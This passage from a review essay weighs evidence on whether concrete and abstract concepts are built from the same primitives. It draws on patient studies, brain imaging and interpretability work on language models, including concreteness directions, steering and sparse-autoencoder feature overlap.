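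Further training can make such information easier to use. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, on human sensory and motor ratings of 2,358 English words. They then used representational similarity analysis to compare how the model and people arranged 1,572 test words. The correlation rose from .19 to .72 after the training.

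Training a model on ratings for some words can improve its ratings for others only if it already has information that connects them. For example, a high sound rating for "thunder" helps with "explosion" only if the model can already relate the two. The training therefore probably taught the model, at least in part, to express information it already had. Two other results support this. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English correlation to .58. It also raised the match for movement from .11 to .35, even though the Dutch ratings covered only the senses.

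But the improvement depended on the form of the training. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers about sensory content instead of on direct ratings, its ratings hardly improved, and on 5 of the 11 scales they were no better than before.

Neither this training nor the steering experiment shows whether "hammer" depends on sensory features more than "justice" does, because the researchers didn't remove any features.

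### Adding vision

If text-only models are missing sensory ingredients, training on images should help, particularly with concrete words. Xu and colleagues found some support for this. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales most closely related to sight in human ratings, and this relation explained 70 per cent of the variation in the improvement. When they compared Gemini with PaLM, it explained only 26 per cent. However, GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images, and the companies hadn't published enough detail to separate the effects of these differences.

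Comparing a text-only model with a vision model built from it is a fairer test. *Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) did this with two sizes of Llama 3.1 and the corresponding Llama 3.2 Vision models, using the same written questions and no pictures. The smaller vision model answered 77.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 68.0 per cent for its text-only counterpart, and the advantage was largest for questions made up of concrete words. The larger vision model's concreteness ratings were also closer to people's than its text-only counterpart's were, especially for concrete words.

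Roy and colleagues take this as evidence that visual training helps most with concrete concepts. They acknowledge that they tested only one family of models and didn't control for how common the words were. A more basic problem is that when Meta released the vision models in 2024, it said it had left the parameters of the underlying text model unchanged. Without a picture to process, a vision model should then answer much as its text-only partner does. A gain of almost ten percentage points would need another explanation, such as a difference in post-training or in how the researchers ran the models.

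Their other evidence is also less specific to concrete words than they suggest. They grouped words by concreteness and measured how tightly each group clustered on a two-dimensional map of the model's activations. For the smaller pair, the vision model reduced the spread of the most concrete words by 0.10 and that of the most abstract words by 0.12.

Other comparisons found little or no benefit from vision. For *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about perception, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin. Across four matched pairs of models, those with vision scored an average of 2.3 percentage points higher. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) had models rate the concreteness of about 2,000 words, and Qwen2.5 made smaller errors than its vision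 counterpart. Qwen3 also did better without vision in the 14-scale rating task.

| Study | Matched pair | Measure | Text only | With vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 11B | questions correct | 68.0% | 77.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2 72B and Qwen2-VL 72B | perception questions correct | 62.3% | 63.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL | typical error in concreteness (lower is better) | 0.75 | 0.98 |
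| Chlapanis and colleagues | Qwen3 8B and Qwen3-VL 8B | correlation with human ratings | .70 | .52 |

In Jiang and colleagues' detailed results, the vision model without a picture had a much larger typical error than the text-only model for concrete words (1.14 against 0.77), but a similar one for abstract words (0.77 against 0.72). This is the opposite of what we would expect if vision supplied the missing ingredients of concrete concepts.

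Adding a related picture reduced the vision model's error for concrete words to 0.82 but increased it for abstract words to 1.07. Pictures tended to push ratings towards "concrete", as if the model were partly rating the picture instead of the word. Fifty people who took a similar test of how easy words are to imagine, with the same kind of pictures, showed no comparable decline in accuracy.

Comparisons with brain activity also conflict. Bavaresco and Fernández (2025), in *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*, found that language-only models captured more experiential information than models trained on both pictures and text, and matched fMRI responses better. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) reports that vision-language models tend to match brain activity better than their language-only counterparts, even without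 a picture. The best models in that study were older designs such as VisualBERT, so a model's design may matter as much as whether it was trained on pictures.

Visual training therefore has no consistent benefit for concrete concepts in these tests. Sensory experience could still matter for these concepts, because text may already supply most of what the tests measure, and training on captioned pictures is a poor substitute for handling objects.

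### Information shared with the brain

*Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (Kolling and Toneva, 2026) compares the ingredients of a model's representations with those of the brain, using fMRI scans of seven people listening to stories. Kolling and Toneva predicted the brain activity from the activations of the language model LLaMA2-7B and, separately, from scores for each word on 65 properties based on Binder's list. Four language models had produced the scores, which earlier work had checked against human judgements.

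Over the whole brain, LLaMA2-7B explained 3.9 per cent of the variance, the 65 properties explained 2.8 per cent, and the two together explained 3.9 per cent. Adding the two separate figures counts the shared variance twice, so the shared variance is their sum minus the combined figure, or 3.9 + 2.8 − 3.9 = 2.8 per cent. This was about 71 per cent of the variance the model explained and almost all of the variance the properties explained.

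Kolling and Toneva then repeated the analysis twice, once with only the ten most concrete properties, such as "face", "music" and "colour", and once with only the ten most abstract, such as "pleasant", "cognition" and "duration". The concrete properties accounted for more of the shared information than the abstract ones across the whole brain and in three of four language-related regions. The difference went in the same direction for at least six of the seven people.

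This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a text-trained model lacks the ingredients of concrete concepts. But it doesn't show that the model represents concrete properties better than abstract ones. The model accounted for nearly all the brain activity that the full set of properties could predict, so the shared part is large whenever the properties predict brain activity well. The concrete properties may predict it better than the abstract ones do, perhaps because they are easier to score or vary more in these stories.

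The division into concrete and abstract properties is also rough, because it depends on how concrete each property's name is. "Complexity" counts as abstract, although its scores are closely related to those for vision, shape and pattern. The properties overlap, as Binder's ratings do, so removing any one reduced the shared part by at most about 3 per cent, while removing 20 together reduced it by 27 per cent.

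## Whether abstract concepts are organised differently

"Hammer" and "justice" could draw on the same features and still differ in structure. They might differ in which concepts they are close to, how much their meanings change between sentences, or how their features fit together. Psychologists have defended each possibility, but only the last might also require different primitives.

### Categories and associations

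In 2005, the neuropsychologists Sebastian Crutch and Elizabeth Warrington proposed that people organise concrete concepts mainly by similarity and abstract ones mainly by association. On this view, "dog" is close to "wolf" because the animals are alike, while "theft" is close to "punishment" because the two occur in the same situations.

Their main evidence came from a woman called AZ, who had severe trouble understanding words. She saw four written words, heard one of them and had to point to it. As Hoffman explains, healthy people find this easy because they can match the sounds to the letters without thinking about meaning. Patients like AZ have largely lost that ability and have to rely on meaning, so they make more mistakes when the four words are closely related. Their mistakes therefore suggest which concepts are close together.

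AZ saw four kinds of related words. Zhang, Han and Bi (2013), in *Are abstract and concrete concepts organized differently?*, give these examples:

| | Similar in meaning | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | goose, crow, sparrow, pigeon | farmer, cow, barn, soil |
| Abstract | boil, fry, bake, cook | exercise, healthy, fitness, jogging |

With concrete words, AZ did worse on similar words than on unrelated ones, but association made no difference. With abstract words, she did worse on associated words, and similarity made no difference.

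A second patient, FBI, who had deep dyslexia, did the matching task and also read the words aloud. Some sets were grouped by category, such as "yacht, dinghy, canoe, ferry, barge" for concrete words and "fury, anger, rage, annoyance, wrath" for abstract ones. Others were grouped by association, such as "dagger, blood, ambulance, policeman, handcuffs" and "democracy, republic, freedom, politics, election". In both tasks, category affected his performance on the concrete words, while association affected it on the abstract ones. Shallice and Cooper take this as evidence that the two kinds of concept differ qualitatively, not just quantitatively.

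Crutch and Warrington's team found the pattern in other patients too, and in healthy people who had to spot the odd word out in a group. With concrete words, people were faster when the remaining words were similar, and with abstract words, when they were associated. But when Hamilton and Coslett gave the matching task to a patient with the same disorder as AZ, similarity and association each interfered with both kinds of word. They suspected that AZ had been doing so badly on some sets that related words couldn't make her any worse.

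### Problems with the word sets

AZ's abstract words were not very abstract. Some described actions people can see, such as jogging or frying an egg. When Zhang and colleagues translated the sets into Chinese and asked people to rate them from 1 (abstract) to 7 (concrete), the abstract sets averaged about 4. Almost all of AZ's concrete words were nouns, compared with 57 per cent of the abstract ones, so the results might reflect a difference between nouns and verbs.

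"Similar" also meant something different for each kind of word. The similar concrete words belonged to one category, like "goose" and "crow", but the similar abstract words were near-synonyms. The abstract sets meant to be only associated were also fairly similar in meaning, with a similarity rating of 4.0 out of 7, compared with 2.6 for the associated concrete sets. Some of the interference that Crutch and Warrington attributed to association could therefore have come from similarity.

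Zhang and colleagues ran a new test with healthy students in Beijing, who translated Chinese words into English aloud. Each short set of words came up four times in a mixed order. Related words usually slow people down in this task, probably because several possible answers become active and compete. The first experiment used AZ's words, the second only nouns and the third only verbs, with 24 students in each. All three gave the same pattern:

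| Words in the set | Crutch and Warrington's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete, similar | slower | slower |
| Concrete, associated | no effect | no significant effect |
| Abstract, similar | no effect | slower |
| Abstract, associated | slower | slower |

So similarity also matters for abstract words, at least in this task. It may matter less than the result suggests, because near-synonyms in Chinese can have the same English translations, and students may have lost time choosing between "fear" and "scare".

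The evidence that association matters only for abstract words is also weak. An effect that is significant for only one kind of word may still be about the same size in both. When Zhang and colleagues compared the patterns for concrete and abstract words directly, the difference was not significant across participants in any experiment. When they analysed all the words together, association slowed people more for abstract words, but adding this interaction explained only about one per cent more of the variation in response times. They conclude that both kinds of concept have both kinds of connection, but that association matters more for abstract ones.

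Some abstract concepts seem to form categories, as animals and tools do, which we wouldn't expect if they had only associative links. In *Taxonomic structure in a set of abstract concepts*, Persichetti, Shao and colleagues (2024) tested 50 abstract nouns. They asked 828 people to pick the odd one out from sets of three nouns, covering all 19,600 possible sets. They did this twice with different people, and the similarities between nouns in the two runs correlated at .91. In both runs, 39 of the nouns fell into the same five groups: positive emotions, negative emotions, quantities, thinking and social life. The two emotion groups also joined into a larger one, much as birds and mammals join into animals.

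People had unlimited time to choose the odd one out, so they might have invented the groups on the spot. Persichetti and colleagues therefore tested 25 other people with semantic priming, showing one word a quarter of a second before another. People judged whether the second word was abstract or concrete, and they responded faster when both words came from the same category. The benefit did not differ significantly between abstract categories and concrete ones such as fruit and tools.

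This comparison is fairer than Crutch and Warrington's because it uses broad categories for both kinds of word instead of synonyms for one of them. The sample of 25 may still have been too small to detect a moderate difference, and words for negative emotions may prime one another partly because they are all unpleasant. But the result is hard to reconcile with a strict division in which only concrete concepts are organised by category.

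### Words that occur together

Abstract words might depend more on association because of how people use them. Hoffman measured how often the words in Crutch and Warrington's sets appear within 100 words of each other in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. He divided each count by the number expected by chance. For example, if two words each appear in one in a thousand stretches of text, they should appear together by chance in about one in a million. If they actually appear together in 20 in a million, the pair scores 20.

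Unrelated words scored close to 1, and related words scored much higher. Similar words occurred together more than associated words when the words were concrete, but less when they were abstract.

Hoffman's explanation is that synonyms are alternatives for the same place in a sentence. Someone testing an idea may call it a theory, a hypothesis or a premise, but has little reason to use all three. But "test" and "theory" often appear together. Similar concrete things are seldom interchangeable and tend to be found in the same places, like bowls and plates in a kitchen, so people mention them together.

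If this is right, one rule could produce both of Crutch and Warrington's patterns. The rule would be that two concepts become close when they share features and also when people often encounter them together. Similar concrete words, such as "bowl" and "plate", share features and often occur together. Abstract synonyms share features but seldom occur together, while abstract associates often occur together but share few features. The brain could then organise both kinds of concept in the same way, and the difference would come from how people encounter them in the world and in conversation.

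Other evidence also suggests that patterns of word use matter more for abstract words. In *Semantic Neighborhood Effects for Abstract versus Concrete Words*, Danguecan and Buchanan (2016) used a model of word use to measure how tightly each word's neighbours cluster around it. They tested 44 concrete and 44 abstract words in four tasks, including telling words from non-words and judging whether a word fitted a sentence. Neighbourhood density consistently affected response times for abstract words, but not always for concrete ones. These results don't separate association from similarity, because models of word use can place both associates and synonyms close together.

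Brain activity also reflects these patterns. *Modelling brain representations of abstract concepts* reports that a word-based model matched activity in the inferior parietal cortex, even after the researchers adjusted for how pleasant and how arousing the 61 abstract nouns were. A version trained on 100,000 sentences instead of the full 45 million still matched brain activity.

The researchers then asked which surrounding words determine how a model represents abstract nouns. A reader might learn what "justice" means from abstract words nearby, such as "freedom" and "equality", or from concrete ones, such as "judge" and "prison". They trained one model on text with all the concrete words deleted, and another on text with all the abstract words deleted except the 61 nouns. Both models matched the brain, with no significant difference between them.

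So the relations among abstract nouns can be recovered from concrete words alone, which counts against the idea that abstract concepts form a separate web. But the experiment had little chance of finding a difference, because the two models' similarities correlated at .78. The concrete text was also more than four times as long as the abstract text. Since people saw only abstract nouns in the scanner, the study can't show whether the brain organises concrete nouns differently.

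### Meanings that change with context

A concept can also be harder to use because its meaning varies with context. "Spinach" means much the same thing everywhere, but "life", Hoffman's example, can mean being alive, the course of a person's existence, a prison sentence or the energy of a play.

This idea grew out of the context-availability model, the main rival to dual coding. In the 1980s, Paula Schwanenflugel and colleagues asked people how easily they could imagine a context for various words. Abstract words scored lower, and the scores predicted performance well. But the ratings couldn't show whether abstract words have too few contexts or so many that none stands out.

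Hoffman and colleagues tried to settle this by measuring semantic diversity, which is how much the passages containing a word differ from one another. "Spinach" scored 0.99 and "life" 2.13, while words such as "also" and "which" scored highest, at about 2.4. Words that are hard to picture tended to score higher, so abstract words seem to have too many contexts rather than too few. Generality rather than abstractness may explain part of this, as in Bolognesi's comparison of word contexts.

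A word with many meanings requires more semantic control, the processes that select the meaning that fits the context. Some people lose this control after a stroke while their knowledge seems to survive. They may match "bank" with "money" but not with "river", or say "nuts" when they see a picture of a squirrel. Hoffman and colleagues studied such patients in two experiments in which they judged which words were closest in meaning:

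- Six patients all did worse with abstract words than with concrete ones. Reading a sentence that put the word in a suitable context helped them, and it helped more with abstract words. An irrelevant sentence made them worse.
- Among 13 patients, semantic diversity predicted mistakes better than either word frequency or how easy a word was to picture. It did not predict mistakes in people with semantic dementia, who lose the knowledge itself.

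The same team used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left inferior frontal gyrus in healthy people. This slowed their judgements of abstract words by about 150 milliseconds but did not slow their judgements of concrete words. The slowing disappeared when a sentence supplied the context. In a brain-scanning study, a suitable sentence also lowered activity in this area and raised it in the anterior temporal lobe, the proposed hub for concepts.

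On this account, "justice" and "hammer" can have the same primitives, and the frontal area is more active for "justice" because selecting the right part of its meaning is harder. This would explain one of the most consistent findings in brain imaging without assuming that abstract concepts have a separate code or separate primitives.

Shallice and Cooper aren't convinced by the experiment with magnetic pulses. The pulses made people slower but not less accurate, and the effect was only just significant. People who had read a sentence had already met the main word, so they had less left to understand. We would therefore expect a smaller delay even if the frontal area were just as important. Shallice and Cooper add that abstract words such as "checkmate" hardly seem to depend on context.

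These are reasonable objections to that experiment, but they don't apply to the 13 patients, whose mistakes followed semantic diversity without any added sentences. The evidence that control contributes to the difficulty of abstract words is therefore fairly good, but it is less clear that context removes the whole difference. *Brain Signatures of Embodied Semantics and Language* reviews studies of the N400, an electrical response of the brain about 400 milliseconds after a word. In some studies, a suitable sentence cancelled the difference between concrete and abstract words, while in others context and concreteness had separate effects. Control also can't easily explain why some patients lose mainly concrete words, since concrete words should need less control.

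### Meanings that need roles and possibilities

Shallice and Cooper think the difference goes deeper. In the hub-and-spoke account, they argue, a concrete concept amounts to a list of features. Something is a bicycle if it is a vehicle, has a seat, has wheels, can be ridden, and so on. They write the meaning of "hope" quite differently:

hope(X) = desire(X) and believe(possible(X))

Here X is not an object but a state of affairs, such as a sunny weekend, and it may never happen. The formula also has one element inside another, because what the person believes is that X is possible. "Promise" makes a good test of the argument, which runs as follows:

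1. A list of features records which properties a concept has, but not how they fit together.
2. "Promise" depends on who has which role. If Anna promises Ben a lift, Ben wants the lift and Anna will drive. If Anna requests a lift from Ben, Anna wants it and Ben will drive. Both involve two people, speech, a future action and someone who wants it, so a simple list can't tell a promise from a request.
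3. A promise concerns something that hasn't happened. Anna has made a promise even if she never gives Ben the lift.
4. A promise has one state inside another. Anna tells Ben that she intends to drive him, so the intention is part of what she says.
5. Concrete concepts need none of this.
6. Abstract concepts therefore need a system that can do more than store lists, and Shallice and Cooper place it in or around the left inferior frontal gyrus.

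Adding features such as "wanted by the listener" to the list separates a promise from a request, but the new feature already contains a role. The number of features needed also doubles with each level of belief. With two people and 50 properties, we need 100 features. We need another 200 for what each person believes about those, and another 400 for what each person believes about those beliefs. People understand "she thinks he believes she promised" without having learned a feature for it, so they presumably build it from parts. The first four steps of the argument seem sound.

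The fifth step is much weaker. A gift is concrete, because people can see and hold it. Shallice and Cooper themselves point out that we can see one person hand a book to another but can't see that the book is a gift. To recognise it as a gift, we need a giver, a recipient and an object in the right roles. A library book can change hands in the same way, but the borrower is supposed to return it, which again involves a future that may not happen.

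Even a concrete concept like "bicycle" involves possibility, because a bicycle that nobody has ever ridden can still be ridden. Shallice and Cooper treat "can be ridden" as an ordinary feature that the brain's action system supplies, but then that system must be able to represent possible actions as well as actual ones.

Not every abstract concept needs much structure, either. Shallice and Cooper accept that some can do without the logic of possibility. "Joy" may be little more than a kind of feeling. The need for structure therefore seems to cut across concreteness:

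| | Needs little structure | Needs roles or possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | pebble | gift |
| Abstract | joy | promise |

Structure may still be more common among abstract concepts, but nobody seems to have counted. An older theory held that word meanings in general have structure. As Shallice and Cooper recount, George Miller and Philip Johnson-Laird described the meaning of "lose" as a small program. A person loses something if they have it and then, without intending to give it up, no longer have it. This definition applies equally to losing a set of keys and losing a right.

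If "desire", "believe" and "possible" are primitives, abstract and concrete concepts probably share them, though many concrete concepts use them less. The concrete concept "gift", for example, seems to involve the giver's intention, and "bicycle" involves a possibility.

### Evidence for a separate system

Shallice and Cooper connect their theory with Crutch and Warrington's results. If abstract concepts represent events, words such as "gamble", "casino", "poker" and "chance" should interfere with one another because they all belong to one scene. But "farmer", "cow", "barn" and "soil" also belong to one scene, and AZ had no trouble with them. The theory explains this difference only if people can understand "cow" without thinking about the farm but can't understand "gamble" without thinking about a bet, which is plausible but not shown by the patients' results.

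They also cite a study in which people with damage to the left side of the prefrontal cortex gave more than four times as many concrete interpretations of proverbs, such as "all that glitters is not gold", as healthy people did. The patients may have been unable to build the abstract meaning, or they may have built both meanings and failed to suppress the literal one, which would be a problem of control.

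The scans with added sentences may help to separate these explanations. If the frontal area builds the structure of an abstract concept, it should still have to do so when the context is clear. If it selects among meanings, it should have less to do. Activity fell when the context was clear, which favours the control explanation, although Shallice and Cooper could reply that people had already built the structure while reading the sentence. They also leave open whether the area stores abstract meanings or only helps to put them together. In either case, a system that can handle roles and possibilities could also handle a plain list, so the brain wouldn't need separate systems for "promise" and "pebble".

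### Roles and beliefs in language models

Researchers can use artificial networks to test whether a single system can do both. Recent studies have found that language models can keep track of roles, even though they represent words as lists of numbers, which might seem to have the same weakness as lists of features.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how models continue patterns such as ABA, in which the first and third items are the same. They found three groups of attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Heads in the early layers replace each item with a variable that marks its place in the pattern, like the letters A and B. Heads in the middle layers predict the next variable, and heads in the later layers look up the item it stands for. The variables depend on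 how the items relate to one another, not on what they mean, so the same mechanism can work for any words.

A model also needs to separate what is true from what someone believes. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues gave Llama models short stories in which two characters each change an object, for example by filling a bottle with beer, and may not see what the other does. The models had to say what a character believed about an object. By altering the models' activations, the researchers found that the models give each character, object and state a kind of label for its order in the story. The models store matching labels together and use them later to find the right answer. When the story stated that one character could see the other, the models also represented that relation.

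These mechanisms do much of what Shallice and Cooper say a list can't do. They bind things to roles and can represent a belief that differs from the facts. The stories were about bottles and cups, so the mechanisms aren't specific to abstract concepts. The relation vectors that Opiełka and colleagues found for "opposite" and "category" are a simpler example of relational information in the same kind of network.

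However, both studies examined relations that the prompt sets up, such as who filled which bottle. A model could track those perfectly and still represent the word "promise" itself only through loose associations with "keep", "break" and "vow". The success of a single network also doesn't show that the brain uses a single system, but it does show that a system can represent roles and beliefs without separate parts for abstract and concrete concepts.

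## How language models separate concrete from abstract words

Researchers have found a direction in language models' activation space along which concrete nouns tend to score high and abstract nouns low. Pushing activations along this direction changes what the models write. Words at opposite ends of it can still be built from the same primitives, so comparing which features are active for each group is a more direct test. So far, only small experiments have done this.

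### Finding a direction for concreteness

A window in a wall is concrete, but a window of opportunity is not. Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, looked for this difference in four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-OSS 20B. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected 25,000 Wikipedia sentences, each containing a noun from Brysbaert's concreteness ratings.
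2. They gave the model each sentence, followed by a question about how concrete the noun was in that sentence, on a scale from 1 to 5. They recorded the activation at the end of the question, where the model was about to answer.
3. In each layer, they averaged the activations for 2,256 sentences with nouns rated 4 or higher, and separately for 2,116 sentences with nouns rated 2 or lower. They then subtracted one average from the other.
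4. They combined the results from all the layers into one direction, using singular value decomposition, a method that finds the main direction in a set of vectors.

The formula for the third step is

w = μ_high − μ_low

where μ_high is the average activation for the concrete nouns and μ_low is the average for the abstract ones. Researchers call w the difference-of-means direction.

For the test, GPT-5.1 wrote a literal and a figurative sentence for each of 600 very concrete nouns. For "ladder", one sentence was about climbing to a shelf and the other about a career. Two people checked the sentences, and Ghosh and Jiang used 500 pairs. They measured how well the literal and figurative sentences were separated using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen literal sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen figurative one. Guessing gives 0.5. All four models reached about 0.90 from the middle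 layers onwards.

The same direction also worked on published collections of figurative language without further training. For Llama, it separated idioms from literal uses with an AUROC of 0.95, and metaphors with 0.93 to 0.96. Classifiers trained on the full activations for each collection scored 0.95 to 0.99. The direction did worse on metonymy, in which a word stands for something connected with it, as when "the city" means the people who live there. It scored 0.60 on one collection and 0.86 on another.

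The weaker results for metonymy make sense if the direction represents concreteness, because the people of a city are as concrete as its buildings. But the scores for metaphor seem almost too high for concreteness alone to explain. Literal text is full of abstract nouns such as "idea", which should score low for concreteness even though they aren't metaphors. Unless the literal examples contained mostly concrete nouns, the direction must also respond to something besides concreteness.

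### A rating question and repeated nouns

The direction comes from activations recorded while the models were working out a concreteness rating, so it might separate high ratings from low ones rather than concrete meanings from abstract ones. The same method would probably have found a direction for danger if the models had been asked to rate how dangerous each thing was.

Ghosh and Jiang had good reason to include a question in the prompt, because these models process text from left to right. When they reach "chain" in "chain of events", they haven't yet processed "of events". But the results depended on the question's wording. When the prompt contained only the question, a small network could predict human ratings from the activations with a correlation of .98 if the noun came last, but only about .80 if it came earlier. Ghosh and Jiang chose the wording with the highest correlation.

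The .98 may also be too high because of repeated nouns. The 25,000 sentences contain 15,853 different nouns, so at least 9,147 sentences repeat a noun from another sentence. When the prompt leaves out the sentence, a repeated noun gives the same prompt. If one copy was in the training data and another in the test data, the network could have remembered the rating. Ghosh and Jiang don't say that they kept all copies of a noun on the same side of the split.

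However, repeated nouns can't explain the AUROC of 0.90. Every noun in that test appears in one literal and one figurative sentence, so remembering that "ladder" is concrete would raise both scores equally. A more serious problem is that the figurative sentences tend to be about abstract topics, such as salaries, careers and company plans. The direction might respond to the topic of the sentence instead of the meaning of the noun. Testing sentences that use "ladder" literally but are about abstract topics would help to distinguish these two explanations.

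In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) avoided both the rating question and the repeated nouns. They used ten models and almost 10,000 English words, with human data on 58 properties such as concreteness, pleasantness and frequency. They gave the models each word by itself, in a question about its meaning, and in 50 ordinary sentences whose activations they averaged. They then predicted each property from the activations with a linear formula, and subtracted the same method's score on shuffled data from the result. Each word counted only once, so no word could be in both the training and the test data.

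This method still recovered concreteness, so the information doesn't depend on asking for a rating. But it also recovered dozens of other properties, so concreteness isn't unusual in this respect.

The two studies differ on where in a model this information is found. Ghosh and Jiang found that concreteness was already easy to predict in the earliest layers, while Tikhomirova and Wulff found that it peaked in later layers than simpler properties such as word frequency. The way researchers extract the activations may explain the difference, since Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the extraction method affected the results about as much as the choice of model did.

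Ghosh and Jiang also conclude that the later layers compress concreteness into a single dimension. Their method makes this conclusion hard to avoid, because the difference between two averages is always a single vector. They tried using up to three more directions, and the separation got worse. But they averaged the scores from all the directions, so a second direction could have worsened the separation even if it was useful.

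The single direction may also fit the later layers best because activations usually get larger from layer to layer, so the later layers probably influenced it most.

### Steering between literal and figurative

Ghosh and Jiang then tested whether the direction affects what the models write. They asked each model to rewrite sentences clearly and naturally, and changed its activations in one layer as it did so:

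h_steered = h + αu

Here h is the original activation, u is the concreteness direction scaled to length 1, and α is the size of the push. They set α to 40 to make the rewrites more literal and to −40 to make them more figurative. Two people judged the results for 100 sentences of each kind.

| Model | Literal sentences that became figurative, without → with steering | Figurative sentences that became literal, without → with steering |
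|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 → 12 | 42 → 71 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 → 10 | 45 → 68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 → 9 | 52 → 67 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0 → 15 | 39 → 75 |

The task didn't involve any ratings, so this is good evidence that the direction represents more than an upcoming answer. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents concreteness, because the judges decided whether whole sentences were literal or figurative, not how concrete the nouns were. For example, one steered rewrite became figurative by saying that a heavy door "battled" a woman's attempts to open it, but the door was as concrete as before.

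Ghosh and Jiang report no comparison with an equally large push in a random direction, so it is unclear how much of the change is specific to the concreteness direction. They also acknowledge that this direction may contain other properties that correlate with concreteness.

The models may have the relevant concept despite the small effect on literal sentences. Figurative sentences are harder to write, and *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that a concept can be present in a form that this kind of steering can't reach.

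### Why a direction doesn't identify the parts

A difference-of-means direction would look the same whether concrete and abstract words had different features or the same features in different amounts. Suppose a toy network has two features, one for sight and one for emotion. The table gives the strength of each feature for four words, first if every word has both features and then if concrete words have only one and abstract words have only the other.

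| Word | Shared features (sight, emotion) | Score | Separate features (sight, emotion) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hammer | 4, 1 | 3 | 4, 0 | 4 |
| cup | 3, 1 | 2 | 3, 0 | 3 |
| justice | 1, 3 | −2 | 0, 3 | −3 |
| joy | 1, 4 | −3 | 0, 4 | −4 |

With shared features, the concrete words average (3.5, 1) and the abstract ones (1, 3.5), so the difference is (2.5, −2.5). With separate features, the difference is (3.5, −3.5). Both differences point the same way, towards more sight and less emotion, so if we score each word by subtracting emotion from sight, the scores separate the two kinds of word perfectly in both cases. We therefore can't tell from an AUROC of 0.90, or even 1, which case is true of a real model.

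Steering doesn't distinguish the two cases either. Pushing an activation along the direction adds sight and removes emotion in both, so the output could change in the same way.

The direction might not represent a single property. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) compared literal and figurative uses of four adjectives in Phi-2, a small language model. For "cold", one text was about ice and the other about an unfriendly reception. Tuomi subtracted one text's activations from the other's to get a direction for each adjective, then tested these directions by adding them to the model's activations on other texts.

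Tuomi found no single feature for figurative language in Phi-2 and concludes that the model has separate mappings, such as one between temperature and emotion. The direction from figurative to literal "cold" made the model describe the tone of a "sharp" review as "below zero". A general direction from figurative to literal should have made the review sound more like a sharp blade.

Averaging could make separate mappings look like one general direction. In Tuomi's data, the directions for "cold" and "heavy" had a similarity of .58, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Scaling the directions for "cold", "sharp" and "bright" to the same length and averaging them gives a direction with a similarity of about .56 to the one for "heavy". The average would therefore partly separate literal from figurative uses of "heavy", even if the model had no general representation of figurativeness.

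The same procedure works less well for "bright", which has a similarity of only about .10 to the average of the other three. Four adjectives in one small model are too few to show that Ghosh and Jiang's direction arose in this way. But Ghosh and Jiang averaged over thousands of sentences, so their direction could be a mixture of many narrower ones.

### Counting the features that words share

Comparing features addresses the question of primitives more directly, because it can show whether concrete and abstract words activate the same features. An independent researcher who writes as CharlesL tried this in 2026 with Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model from Google. An earlier experiment, *Does GPT-2 Represent Controversy?*, looked for a difference between controversial and neutral topics, using five prompts in each of four groups. The activations instead seemed to divide mainly between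 abstract, social topics and concrete, physical ones.

For Gemma, CharlesL used ten abstract topics, such as censorship and inequality, and ten concrete ones, such as limestone and blood. CharlesL identified the features active for each group with a published sparse autoencoder that has about 16,000 features, then calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features active for both groups divided by the number active for at least one. If one group activates 50 features, the other activates 60, and they share 10, the similarity is 10/100, or 0.10.

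| Comparison | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| Abstract and concrete, first experiment | 0.102 |
| Social and nonsocial | 0.083 |
| Positive and negative, animate and inanimate | 0.28 to 0.29 |
| Abstract and concrete, follow-up with similar prompts | 0.059 |
| Abstract and concrete, four more neutral kinds of prompt | about 0.17 to 0.24 |
| Abstract and concrete, single words or phrases alone | 0.154 |
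| Abstract and concrete, Wikipedia sentences | 0.325 |

The similarity of 0.102 between concrete and abstract prompts is weaker evidence for different parts than it looks. Social and nonsocial prompts shared even fewer features, so the gap isn't specific to abstractness. Limestone and censorship are also very different subjects, and two equally different concrete subjects, such as limestone and football, might share just as few features.

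The wording of the prompts increased the separation. In the first experiment, abstract words appeared in prompts about the nuances of a debate, and concrete words in prompts about what something consists of. Using the same wording for both groups, such as "Tell me about limestone", raised the similarity between them. Similarity was highest in about 280 Wikipedia sentences, where the words appeared in many different contexts. These figures aren't fully comparable, because similarity also depends on how many features are active, and no one has established how much overlap to expect by chance.

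CharlesL also looked for features that were consistently more active for one group. A feature counted as stable if, in at least four of the five kinds of prompt, its average activity was above a minimum level and at least twice as high for one group as for the other. Fifty-seven concrete features and 18 abstract ones were stable. Of these, 33 concrete features and four abstract ones met the test in all five kinds of prompt.

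CharlesL suggests that abstract concepts depend more on the surrounding text, which would fit Hoffman's finding that the meanings of abstract words vary more with context. But the concrete topics included limestone, granite and volcanoes, which could all activate the same features for rocks. Ten concrete words with less in common might have had fewer stable features.

About 30 per cent of the stable features also seemed to be coincidences. One responded to the letter "m", probably because several of the concrete words contain it. Excluding these leaves about 40 concrete features and 12 or 13 abstract ones. All 75 stable features were active somewhere in the Wikipedia sentences, but CharlesL didn't check whether they still favoured the same group of words.

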